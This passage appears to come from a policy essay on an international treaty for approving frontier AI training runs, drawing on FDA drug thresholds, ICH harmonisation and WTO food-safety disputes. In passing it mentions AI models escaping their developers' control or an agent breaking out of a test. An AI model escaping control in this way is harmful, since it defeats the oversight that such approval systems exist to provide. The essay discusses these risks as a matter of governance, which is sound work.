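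The pharmacologist William Wardell had more success by comparing the drugs available in Britain and America one by one. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one suspicious official could block them. In 1974, the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's denials that Americans were missing out. Wardell could make this comparison because Britain had approved drugs that the United States had not. If a single international body decided every application to train frontier AI, nobody could look to another country to see what a refused run would have produced.

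The FDA also faced much more criticism for approving drugs than for refusing them. According to its commissioner, Congress had never held a hearing on a failure to approve a drug, but had held so many criticising approvals that the agency had not tried to count them. But forgone benefits can be very large. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of FDA rules, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

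### Looser thresholds for deadlier diseases

Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, 2019) used American data on the burden of each disease to calculate the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They found that it should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for the less deadly prostate cancer. In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain that the conventional threshold came from industries such as manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than denying a dying patient an effective drug.

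Suppose companies test 200 drugs, half of which work, in trials that, at the usual threshold, have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. The regulator would approve 80 effective drugs and two or three ineffective ones. With a 25% threshold and trials of the same size, it would approve about 98 effective drugs and 25 ineffective ones. Patients who would otherwise die within months might accept that exchange, but patients with a mild disease might not, because ineffective drugs can still have side effects.

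The FDA has not gone nearly that far. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post, notes that the first approach to trial design in the agency's guidance still controls the chance of approving an ineffective drug.

### Who bears the risk

A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug can consent to the risk and bears most of it. Someone killed by a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model, or may live in a country that had no say in its approval. The difference is only partial, because overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, and a medicine discovered with AI would help patients who had never used the model. But one person's willingness to take a risk cannot justify imposing it on people who have not agreed to it.

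Suppose that delaying a run for a year would cause 10,000 deaths by slowing medical research, and that going ahead now would add a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 either way, so a reviewer who compares only expected deaths would be indifferent. A precautionary reviewer might still refuse approval, especially if the new treatments would mostly reach people in rich countries while the catastrophe could kill people anywhere.

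The figure of 10,000 lives would also be a guess. A drug company can measure a drug's benefits in a trial before seeking approval to sell it, but nobody can test an AI model before training it. An applicant might therefore predict in the benefits section of its application that the model will be brilliant at medical research, and in the safety section that it will be only a modest improvement. A treaty should require applicants to use the same forecast in both sections. If the model would be good enough to design new medicines, reviewers should assume that it could also help someone design a pathogen, unless the applicant shows otherwise.

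Members could instead consider benefits only once, when they set the risk limit. Applicants could not then argue for an exception by promising cures, and reviewers would not have to judge such promises. However, the same limit would apply to a model for medical research and one for writing advertisements. If members want to distinguish between them, they could let reviewers consider benefits only when a run slightly exceeds the limit, and count only benefits that existing models could not provide.

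### How developers already take rivals into account

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective". These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though by August the company was rewriting it.

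In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the revision points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. But the same person admits that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

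Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk. Publishing both assessments is useful because a company can add very little to a risk that is already far too high.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. All twelve scored below 25% for how well they defined the risk they would accept, so an outsider would have trouble noticing such a decline.

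Governments also compare themselves with rivals, as the American and Chinese speeches at the UN in September 2026 suggest. Each government could cite the other's position as a reason not to slow down alone.

### How two states approve what neither would approve alone

Suppose states A and B are each considering a training run with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each refuses any run that adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk of one. Whether B's decision should affect A's depends on where the danger comes from.

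| B's decision | Risk A's run adds if the dangers are independent | A's verdict | Risk A's run adds if the danger is shared | A's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2% | refuse | 2% | refuse |
| Approve | 1.96% | refuse | 0% | approve |

The dangers are independent if, for example, either model might escape from its own laboratory. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, if both runs go ahead. A's run adds 1.96 percentage points if B's goes ahead and 2 if it doesn't, so B's run is almost no excuse for A's.

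The danger is shared if it comes from a capability that either run would create, such as a method of attack that criminals would copy as soon as anyone discovered it. If B is going to create the capability anyway, A's run adds no risk. B can correctly reason the same way about A, so both approve, and the world faces a 2% risk that neither state would have accepted alone.

Both states would refuse if each expected the other to refuse. Under the shared danger, if A thinks B will go ahead with probability *q*, A's run adds an expected risk of 2% × (1 − *q*). With a limit of 1%, A approves once it thinks B is more likely than not to go ahead. With a limit of one in 10,000, A would have to be at least 99.5% sure. A strict risk limit therefore also makes it harder to justify a run on a vague suspicion about a rival.

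A's run usually adds some risk, however, because it may create the capability sooner. If B is six months behind, refusing A's run gives everyone six more months to repair vulnerable software. A's run might also make B hurry and take less care, which would add risk that A's reviewers wouldn't find by examining A's laboratory.

The claim that a careful developer should go ahead before a reckless rival does requires even more evidence. Suppose that developer A's run carries a 2% risk and developer B's carries an independent 5% risk. If A's run does not affect B's, approving it raises the total risk from 5% to 6.9%. Approval lowers the total only if A's run reduces the risk from B's by about 39% or more, from 5% to about 3.1%. This might happen if B gives up in response, or if A's run helps defenders find software flaws before B's model can exploit them. The applicant therefore has to show both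 that B is reckless and that its own run would make B's less dangerous.

The argument about rivals also weakens the argument about benefits. If B would create the same dangerous capability anyway, B's model would probably provide many of the same medical advances. An applicant that subtracts the harm a rival would cause from its own risk should also subtract the benefits the rival would provide from its own benefits. Much of the remaining benefit may be an advantage for the applicant and its state, which matters most to a security-driven member.

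### Three ways to handle rivals in a treaty

Members could tell reviewers to judge each run as if no other developer existed. In the example, both runs would exceed the limit, so reviewers would refuse both. A security-driven member would object that this works only if B belongs to the treaty, because otherwise the member would stop its own developer while B went ahead. A precautionary member might object that reviewers would also have to ignore the possibility that approval would speed up a race, or that the risks from several acceptable runs would add up to an unacceptable total.

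Another option is to consider rivals only if reviewers can verify the applicant's evidence about them. A treaty could use conditions like OpenAI's, but have independent reviewers decide whether the applicant met them. Reviewers could check a claim about an existing public model by running the same tests on that model, as they could have done with Anthropic's claim in June that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. A claim about a rival's next model is much harder to check. The best evidence may come from spies, and a security-driven member would not want to show it to reviewers from other states. The member might also fear that the rival would finish training before the reviewers finished checking.

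A precautionary member would worry that there will always be some evidence of a race, and that each approval will add to it for the next application. Even a rule that counted only existing models could let a large risk build up gradually. If each new run added 0.9% to the risk from the models before it, every run would meet a 1% limit, but five of them would add about 4.4% in total. Members could prevent this by measuring the added risk from a fixed date. They could also decline to count other members' planned runs as rivals, since the same body could consider the competing applications together and refuse them all.

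Members could also leave the question of rival developers to a separate political decision. Reviewers would assess, without considering competitors, whether a training run was within the risk limit, and a council of governments could then authorise a run that exceeded it. The council would have to publish its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. Separating the two decisions would prevent reviewers from quietly lowering their risk estimate out of concern about a rival.

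A security-driven member would object if its main rival had a vote on the council, since the rival could use that vote to hold back the member's developers. The security-driven member might demand the right to authorise its own runs in an emergency. A precautionary member would reply that governments would use such a right for the most powerful models, which most need a limit. Splitting the decision could also let reviewers and politicians blame each other. Seidman quotes an FDA official who admitted that the agency sought outside advice partly to spread responsibility for its decisions.

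A separate political decision is probably the best of the three if a capable developer remains outside the treaty, because members can see when they are accepting extra risk and why. To keep these decisions from becoming routine, the treaty could limit each authorisation to one stage of training and require a new vote before the next. If the rival abandoned its project after the first stage, the applicant would have to meet the ordinary limit before continuing.

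## Harmonizing evidence while each state decides, as in medicines

Members that cannot agree on a risk limit, or on whether rivals count, could leave those judgments to each state and agree only on the evidence an applicant must submit. Medicines regulators have worked this way since the 1990s. A company can submit largely the same file on a new drug to regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan, and each then makes its own decision.

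### How regulators agree on evidence

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes the common requirements. Regulators and drug companies' associations from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded it in April 1990, according to the ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). A reform in 2015 opened it to others, and its membership grew from 8 that year to 18 by June 2021. The newer members include the regulators of China, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The ICH does not approve drugs, but by its thirtieth anniversary it had issued nearly 70 guidelines on matters such as how to run a clinical trial and how to report side effects.

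Work on a guideline starts with a concept paper, which the ICH's management committee has to endorse. Experts from regulators and industry then form a working group and appoint someone to lead it, who may come from a company, as EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)* explains. The guideline goes through five steps:

1. The working group agrees on a draft.
2. All ICH members, including the industry associations, confirm that they agree, and the regulators adopt the draft for consultation.
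3. Each regulator consults the public in its own country or region, and the working group revises the text.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

Only regulators can vote on adopting a guideline, and they do so only if they cannot reach consensus. They have formally had the final say since 2012.

One of the most useful results is the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for drug applications that the ICH agreed on in 2000. Companies present their evidence on manufacturing, animal studies and clinical trials in the same order everywhere, and only the opening part, which holds forms and proposed labelling, differs between regions. The layout does not determine how much evidence is enough. Other guidelines partly address that by specifying which studies a company should run, but a regulator can still find the results unconvincing.

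### The same evidence and different verdicts

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' initial decisions matched in 91% of cases. As Paquet explains, agreement rose to 98% after the agencies reconsidered some applications. They still differed on two drugs, which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

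These figures may overstate how alike the agencies are. If two regulators each approved 95% of applications at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. The sample also left out drugs that a company had submitted to only one agency, perhaps because it expected the other to refuse. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Many of the 227 drugs approved by only one agency may never have been submitted to the other, so they can't all be counted as disagreements.

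When the FDA and EMA disagreed about a drug, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about whether it worked. The next most common was that they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA saw later results. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that when the FDA approved a drug at the second attempt, it was mostly because the company had sent it data that the EMA already had. Some apparent differences in strictness were therefore differences in timing. An AI treaty could avoid these by requiring applicants to send every member the same file on the same day.

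Two regulators can also approve the same drug for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that other regulators approved after the FDA had given them expedited approval. In 19 of 28 European cases, it found that the EMA had relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis.

States that agreed completely on the data could still have two kinds of dispute. One is about proof. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients who took it in a trial had fewer hospital visits, on average, than those who took a placebo. In 2019, the EMA's committee considered that the main study had not shown this benefit. A better trial might have settled that disagreement.

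The FDA and EMA disagreed about how much risk was acceptable for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Both relied on the same trial of 1,795 people. After 18 months, patients' scores on an 18-point dementia scale had worsened by 1.21 points with the drug and by 1.66 with a placebo. In July 2023, the FDA called the benefit "clinically meaningful" and converted its provisional approval into a full one, with a prominent warning about swelling and bleeding in the brain. A year later, EMA (2024) called the difference small and recommended refusal because it did not think the benefit outweighed the risk. A larger trial could have measured the 0.45-point difference more precisely, but it could not have shown whether that difference was worth the risk of a brain haemorrhage.

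The EMA reversed its recommendation in November 2024 without a new trial. The company had proposed excluding people with two copies of a gene variant that makes the side effects more likely. Without them, the share of treated patients with brain swelling fell from 12.6% to 8.9%, and the benefit was about the same. The EMA also required repeated brain scans and a controlled access programme (EMA, 2024). The FDA recommends testing for the gene but does not exclude people with two copies, so the two agencies still accept different risks. An AI applicant could similarly persuade a stricter member to approve its model by changing its plan, for instance by keeping the finished model in a guarded facility.

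Even within the EU, governments could not agree on lecanemab. The EMA only makes recommendations, and the European Commission decides after consulting committees of member states. According to Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer's disease in the EU* (2025), two such committees returned "no opinion", meaning neither side had the required majority. The Commission authorised the drug anyway in April 2025.

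### Whether harmonization lowered the requirements

Agreeing on common evidence can weaken a standard. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed studied how the ICH set toxicology standards in the 1990s. They argued that regulators and companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify looser requirements, with little reason to think that patients would benefit. Their 2003 paper, *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, used tests for cancer risk to examine the claim that harmonization could deliver new drugs faster without making them less safe.

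Drug companies had usually tested for cancer risk in two long animal studies, one in rats and one in mice. The ICH proposed letting them replace one of these with a shorter test. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected to the draft in *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996). The FDA already intended to adopt the draft, and regulators and industry had agreed on a text before the public could comment.

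The ICH replies that dropping an uninformative test spares animals and gets useful drugs to patients sooner without lowering the standard. *ICH Looking to Establish New Harmonized Guideline on Carcinogenicity Testing* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that when the ICH set out to revise its cancer guidance in 2012, it promised to do so "without compromising safety". That promise is not evidence of safety, which depends on how many dangerous drugs only the abandoned test would have caught. The ICH is right if there are none, but if there is one in every thousand drugs, the critics have a point, even if most patients would accept that risk for faster approvals.

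Harmonization also makes such a mistake harder to notice, because it removes the kind of difference between countries that Wardell used to show what American patients were missing. An AI treaty could let members keep requiring additional tests at home if they shared the results. Developers would object to the extra cost, but the other members would learn whether the common tests had missed something.

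Industry would probably have more influence in AI than in medicines, because a few developers know the most about testing frontier models. Excluding them from the drafting would produce worse tests. But the treaty does not have to copy the ICH's second step, in which companies are asked to confirm their agreement before regulators adopt a draft. Developers could propose tests and supply data while independent evaluators led the working groups.

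### A common file for training runs

For AI, members could agree on test protocols, reporting formats and minimum sample sizes, and each could then decide whether the results justified approval. The table shows a possible division of work.

| What members would share | Closest equivalent in medicines | What each member would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A standard layout for applications | The Common Technical Document | Whether the file as a whole is convincing |
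| Definitions of incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test | A shared dictionary of medical terms | How many incidents to tolerate |
| Rules for running tests and keeping records | The guideline on good clinical practice | Whether to ask for more tests |
| A minimum number of trials | Guidelines on which studies to run | What failure rate is acceptable, and with what confidence |

Shared protocols would let members learn more from the same amount of testing. Suppose ten members each require 3,000 independent trials of a model's safeguards, but define a failure differently. The developer runs 30,000 trials, but no member can combine the results. If no failures occur, each member can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate by its own definition is below one in 1,000. With a common definition, 30,000 trials without a failure would let all ten members conclude, with the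 same confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Members could still reach different verdicts. Suppose five of the 30,000 trials fail. The observed rate is one in 6,000, and the 95% upper bound is about one in 2,900. A member with a limit of one in 1,000 would approve the model, and a member with a limit of one in 10,000 would refuse it. But neither could reasonably accuse the other of misreading the evidence, and the applicant would know how much safer the second member wanted the model to be.

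Members would have to decide whose needs the minimum number of trials should meet. The stricter member would always have to ask for more than 3,000, but a minimum of 30,000 would make applicants pay for precision that the more lenient member did not need. Automated trials may be cheap enough to require 30,000. For tests led by human experts, a low common minimum with optional additions seems more practical.

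A fixed protocol is risky for AI in a way it is not for medicines, because a developer can train a model on published tests, deliberately or by accident. Members could publish the method and the number of trials but keep the test questions secret. They would then have to trust whoever held the questions, and a security-driven member might suspect a leak to a rival's developer.

The ICH is also slow. It announced the revision of its cancer guidance in May 2012 and issued the final text in August 2022. A protocol that took ten years to revise would be useless for frontier models. The treaty could allow a technical committee to update the tests every few months, but governments would then have less control over changes that could decide whether their own developers passed.

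### Joint testing so far

National AI institutes have started on the technical part of this work. Their network, established in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network held its first exercise in November 2024 and later tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the later exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

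A third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the aim was to build common best practices for testing agents. Its list of participants includes every network member except the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

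In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and confirmed a change of mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2026 the network produced a best-practice document, which UK AISI (2026) presented as a step towards a shared understanding of how AI systems behave.

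This work resembles the first of the ICH's five steps, in which experts agree on a method. Governments have not committed to using the results in approval decisions, and most make no such decisions. This narrower aim may explain why states with very different AI policies could take part. It also means the exercises do not show whether those states would accept one another's tests if a valuable training run depended on the outcome.

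### Why a national refusal protects less

Medicines regulators can tolerate different verdicts because each verdict applies only to the regulator's own market. When the EMA recommended refusing lecanemab, the drug stayed off the European market even though the FDA had approved it, and Americans bore the risk their regulator had accepted. A state that refuses a training run is not protected in this way, because a model trained elsewhere can still escape its developer's control or help someone attack that state's power grid.

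Suppose each of ten members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous application. If the application is for a drug, each mistake exposes only that member's patients, so on average nine of the ten members are protected. But if it is for a training run, and the developer can build its data centre wherever it gets approval, one mistake exposes everyone, and the chance of at least one is about 65%. That chance would be lower if members' mistakes tended to coincide, but the developer could still apply to any member whose limit was loose enough to allow the run.

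Letting each state decide makes more sense for a model's release, at least where the main danger is to its users. A state worried about bad medical advice could keep a chatbot out of its hospitals while its neighbour allowed it. But if a model can carry out cyberattacks, banning its use at home would do little to stop an attacker abroad. Having the same test results as the state that approved the model would not let the refusing state avoid that risk.

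## Reviewing states' reasons instead of their risk limits, as in WTO disputes

A state that decides applications for itself can refuse one because the training run is dangerous or to hold back a rival's developer, and give the same explanation either way. Sharing test results does not reveal the real reason. Food bans raise a similar problem, since a ban on foreign beef can protect consumers from illness or farmers from competition. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) lets each state choose how much risk to accept but allows other states to challenge that state's reasons before a tribunal.

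### What states kept and what they gave up

The SPS Agreement covers measures against pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. It defines a state's "appropriate level of protection" as whatever level that state deems appropriate. The state must meet several conditions in choosing how to achieve that level. The last column of the table is an invented translation of these conditions for a state that refuses a training run.

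| Article | What the state must do | Equivalent for a refused training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Restrict trade only as far as necessary, with sufficient scientific evidence | Refuse only what safety requires, and have evidence for it |
| 3.3 | Give a scientific basis for going beyond an international standard | Explain why the agreed safeguards are not enough |
| 5.1 | Base the measure on a risk assessment | Base the refusal on a risk assessment |
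| 5.5 | Avoid arbitrary differences in protection that discriminate or disguise a trade restriction | Don't refuse a foreign run while approving an equally risky one at home |
| 5.6 | Restrict trade no more than its level of protection requires | Approve with conditions if they would reduce the risk enough |
| 5.7 | If evidence is insufficient, act provisionally, seek more information and review the measure | Refuse for now, look for the missing evidence and reconsider |

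Neven and Weiler, in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, emphasise that these conditions apply even when a state has not discriminated or tried to protect an industry. A government acting in good faith can therefore lose a case because its reasons are poor.

### What the beef hormones case settled

In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO about the ban as it applied to six of these hormones. A panel, which hears WTO disputes first, ruled against the EC in 1997. The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) upheld that result but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

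The panel had made the EC prove that its ban was lawful, partly because the ban went beyond international standards. The appeal judges disagreed, because the complaining state must make its case first, as in other WTO disputes. Choosing a stricter level of protection is an "autonomous right", so a state that does so carries no extra burden of proof. The EC still lost, because the judges found that the United States and Canada had made their case.

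An AI treaty could combine this rule with a burden of proof on developers, who would have to persuade the state that their runs were safe enough. Anyone who challenged a refusal would have to persuade the tribunal that the state's reasons were inadequate.

The appeal judges also found no basis for requiring a state to show a minimum amount of risk. For substances in food, the agreement requires states to evaluate the "potential" for harm, which the judges read as possibility rather than probability. But they excluded the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science cannot prove a substance harmless. A state can therefore act against a very small risk, but not merely because nobody can rule the risk out. The first reviewer in the invented application at the start refused because nothing ruled out the worst forecast, and that reason would not be enough under this ruling.

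The judges also accepted that a responsible government may act on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". They said that a risk assessment should cover risks in "the real world where people live and work and die", as well as those in a laboratory. A state could therefore consider the risk that farmers would misuse hormones, although the EC had not properly assessed it. For AI, the equivalent would be the risk that users get round a model's safeguards.

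The EC lost because it relied on general studies linking hormones to cancer, while the studies of hormone residues in meat had found the residues safe if farmers followed good practice. One of the panel's experts, Dr Lucier, did estimate that one woman in every million would get breast cancer from eating meat from treated cattle. The judges calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases in an EU of 371 million people, though the total would be roughly half that because Lucier's estimate covered only women. They gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of residues in such meat, not because the risk was too small.

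The EC also invoked the precautionary principle. The judges declined to decide whether it had become a general rule of international law. They thought the agreement already reflected the principle in places, and that panels should remember that governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" when harm could be irreversible. But the principle did not remove the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. As in *Pulp Mills*, a state that wanted the principle to have more legal effect would have needed to write that into the treaty.

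### Zero risk is allowed, if a state says so

Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases. In its 1998 ruling on that ban, the WTO Appellate Body noted that a state may choose "zero risk" as its level of protection. Australia instead said it wanted to reduce the risk to "very low levels", but a complete ban reduced it to zero.

The panel had inferred Australia's level of protection from its quarantine rules. The appeal judges objected that the choice was "a prerogative of the Member concerned", so a tribunal could not replace a state's declared aim with its own. But a state has to declare its aim precisely enough for others to check whether a milder measure would achieve it. It can do this in words, but if the declaration is too vague, a panel may infer the aim from what the state does.

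Australia lost partly because its risk assessment described what was possible too vaguely. For pests and diseases, the agreement requires an evaluation of "likelihood", which is a stricter test than the "potential" it requires for substances in food. Borrowing either word for an AI treaty would determine, perhaps without the delegates noticing, whether a state could refuse a run because of a danger whose probability nobody had estimated.

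Australia had also been inconsistent. It allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a disease risk as the salmon. A 1995 draft report recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the 1996 final report recommended keeping the ban and did not explain the change. The panel suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry. The appeal judges accepted the unexplained change as one of several signs that the ban was a disguised trade restriction.

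Comparisons like this would be useful for AI because they don't require measuring the probability of a catastrophe. If a state refused a foreign training run and approved a domestic one with similar computing power, test results and security, it would have to explain the difference. Reviewers should keep their drafts so that a tribunal can see whether a conclusion changed after ministers became involved.

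Under Article 5.6, a complainant must show that a measure is too restrictive by identifying an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the state's level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. But the judges could not apply this test because Australia's report had never properly compared the alternatives. A state that fails to study milder options can thus make it harder for a complainant to prove that one would have worked. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring any state that refuses approval to assess the conditions the applicant had offered.

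### When there is too little evidence to assess the risk

Article 5.7 lets a state act before it has enough evidence for a full risk assessment. Prevost (2005) gives the example of officials who find insects in a harbour and act without waiting for test results. The state must then look for more evidence and review its decision within a reasonable time.

Japan tried to use this provision to defend its restrictions on American apples, which it feared might carry fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. In 2003, the WTO Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Scientists had studied fire blight extensively, and their work pointed to a negligible risk from the apples, so Japan could not rely on the uncertainty that remained. Prevost thinks that this ruling and earlier ones confined precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7.

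The EC later used the provision for hormones. In 2003 it replaced its original ban with a permanent ban on oestradiol and provisional bans on the other five hormones. A panel held that the EC needed a "critical mass" of new evidence before it could call the science on those five insufficient. The WTO Appellate Body considered this too strict in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008). New evidence can be enough if it casts doubt on the earlier conclusions, even if it does not overturn them.

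For a planned frontier model, the evidence will often be insufficient even in the Japanese sense, because nobody can test the model yet. Most refusals would then be provisional, so the duty to seek more evidence would matter a great deal. A state could fulfil that duty by approving the training run in stages and testing the model after each one. If it could instead refuse every stage and wait for better science, a provisional refusal would be hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

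### How closely a tribunal should look

In the hormones case, the EC wanted the panel to check only whether it had followed the required procedure. The appeal judges rejected both this approach and the opposite extreme, in which a tribunal decides the scientific question afresh. They required an "objective assessment of the facts", which left much undecided.

Their 2008 ruling specified that a panel should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable science support a state's risk assessment, and whether the assessment supports the measure. It should not decide whether the assessment is correct. The judges faulted the panel for choosing between the experts' views itself. They also objected that two of its experts had worked on the international evaluations that the EC was disputing. An AI tribunal would have the same problem if it asked the people who designed the common tests whether a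 state was right to distrust those tests.

To see what difference the standard of review makes, suppose a state's limit on the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000. It refuses a run because one qualified team puts the risk at one in 2,000. Four other teams put it below one in 20,000.

| Standard of review | What the tribunal asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | Which estimate is right? | Probably overturns the refusal, since four of the five teams find the risk acceptable |
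| Total deference | Did the state follow the required procedure? | Upholds the refusal if it did |
| Review of reasoning | Is the team qualified, and do its evidence and method support its estimate? | Upholds the refusal if the team's work stands up |

A review of reasoning can still be demanding. In 2010, the WTO Appellate Body ruled on Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand. Australia argued that its analysts' expert judgments on individual steps deserved less scrutiny than their overall conclusion. The Appellate Body disagreed and expected the analysts to explain how they had reached those judgments.

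In one of the disputed steps, the analysts gave any "negligible" event a probability between zero and one in a million, with every value equally likely. The average is one in two million. If 150 million apples arrived in a year (an invented figure), that average would imply 75 such events a year, while a true probability of one in a billion would imply one about every seven years. The panel and the appeal judges concluded that the method could exaggerate the risk without needing to know the true probability. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with an AI model that answers billions of requests.

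Scholars disagree about whether this scrutiny leaves states enough freedom. Critics object that a tribunal that can call a risk assessment inadequate is in effect deciding how much proof a state needs before it may protect its people. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the appeal judges against this charge and calls their approach "rather sensitive". But it concedes that their tests for sufficient evidence and adequate risk assessments may impair a state's right to choose its level of protection. Taylor argues that the agreement can protect health effectively, and cites the aftermath of the salmon case. Australia lifted its ban in July 1999 and announced new import rules. Canada challenged those too, but a panel accepted all but one provision.

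The state defending its restrictions lost in 1998 (twice), 2003 and 2010, and the 2008 ruling left the legality of the hormone bans undecided. This record is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because governments tend to challenge the measures they think they can defeat. The salmon case suggests that a state can keep strict protection if it does the analysis properly.

### How the disputes ended

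*Dispute Settlement* (2000), a letter to Canada's WTO ambassador, records that Canada and Australia settled the remaining salmon dispute by agreement in May 2000. The hormones dispute lasted much longer. In 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against European exports worth $116.8 million a year. The EC kept its ban despite the retaliatory duties.

The two sides made a deal in 2009. The EC opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had not received growth hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. The United States gradually dropped its duties. In 2019, after other exporters had taken much of the quota, the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years. The ban on hormone-treated meat remained. In effect, Europe kept its level of protection in exchange for giving American farmers better access for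 beef that it considered safe.

A state that loses before a WTO panel can now prevent a final ruling by appealing. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments to it, and a panel's ruling has no binding effect while an appeal is pending. Some members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Australia, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. If an AI treaty required unanimity to appoint judges, one dissatisfied member could disable the treaty's tribunal in the same way. Letting judges serve until their successors take office would make this harder.

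### What would work for training runs

Reviewing reasons would suit AI better than asking a tribunal to decide how likely a catastrophe is. Judges could notice that a state refusing approval had ignored the applicant's test results or contradicted another decision, without choosing between the worried and sceptical forecasters. Governments have already used the WTO rulings outside trade. In an arbitration over Britain's ban on fishing for sandeels, the UK submitted the WTO Appellate Body's ruling on salmon and the EU submitted the one on Japan's apples.

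The treaty would need to adapt the hormones ruling. The judges wanted evidence about the particular substance in the particular kind of food, but the best evidence about a planned model usually concerns its predecessor. Copying this requirement literally would defeat many reasonable refusals. The treaty could accept evidence about earlier models if the state explained why it expected the new one to behave similarly.

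The other problem is access to information. The United States and Canada had assessed one of the six hormones, melengestrol acetate, but refused to submit the studies because they were confidential. The EC lost on that hormone too, because it had no risk assessment of its own. A developer's home state could likewise refuse to share test results. The treaty should therefore prevent a complainant from relying on a gap in the evidence if its own developer is withholding the missing evidence.

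Security-driven states would object to explaining themselves. Article 5.8 of the SPS Agreement requires a state to give its reasons for a measure that hurts another state's exports and does not follow an international standard. Under a similar rule for AI, governments whose citizens lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have demanded an explanation from Washington. If the reasons relied on secret intelligence, the American government would probably have claimed a security exception, as trade treaties allow. An AI treaty could let a few judges with security clearance see the secret evidence, but rival states might not agree on who should be cleared.

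### A choice that does not stop at the border

The SPS Agreement can let each state choose its own level of protection because the choice concerns life and health "within its territory". With beef, as with medicines, each population mostly bears the risk that its own government accepted.

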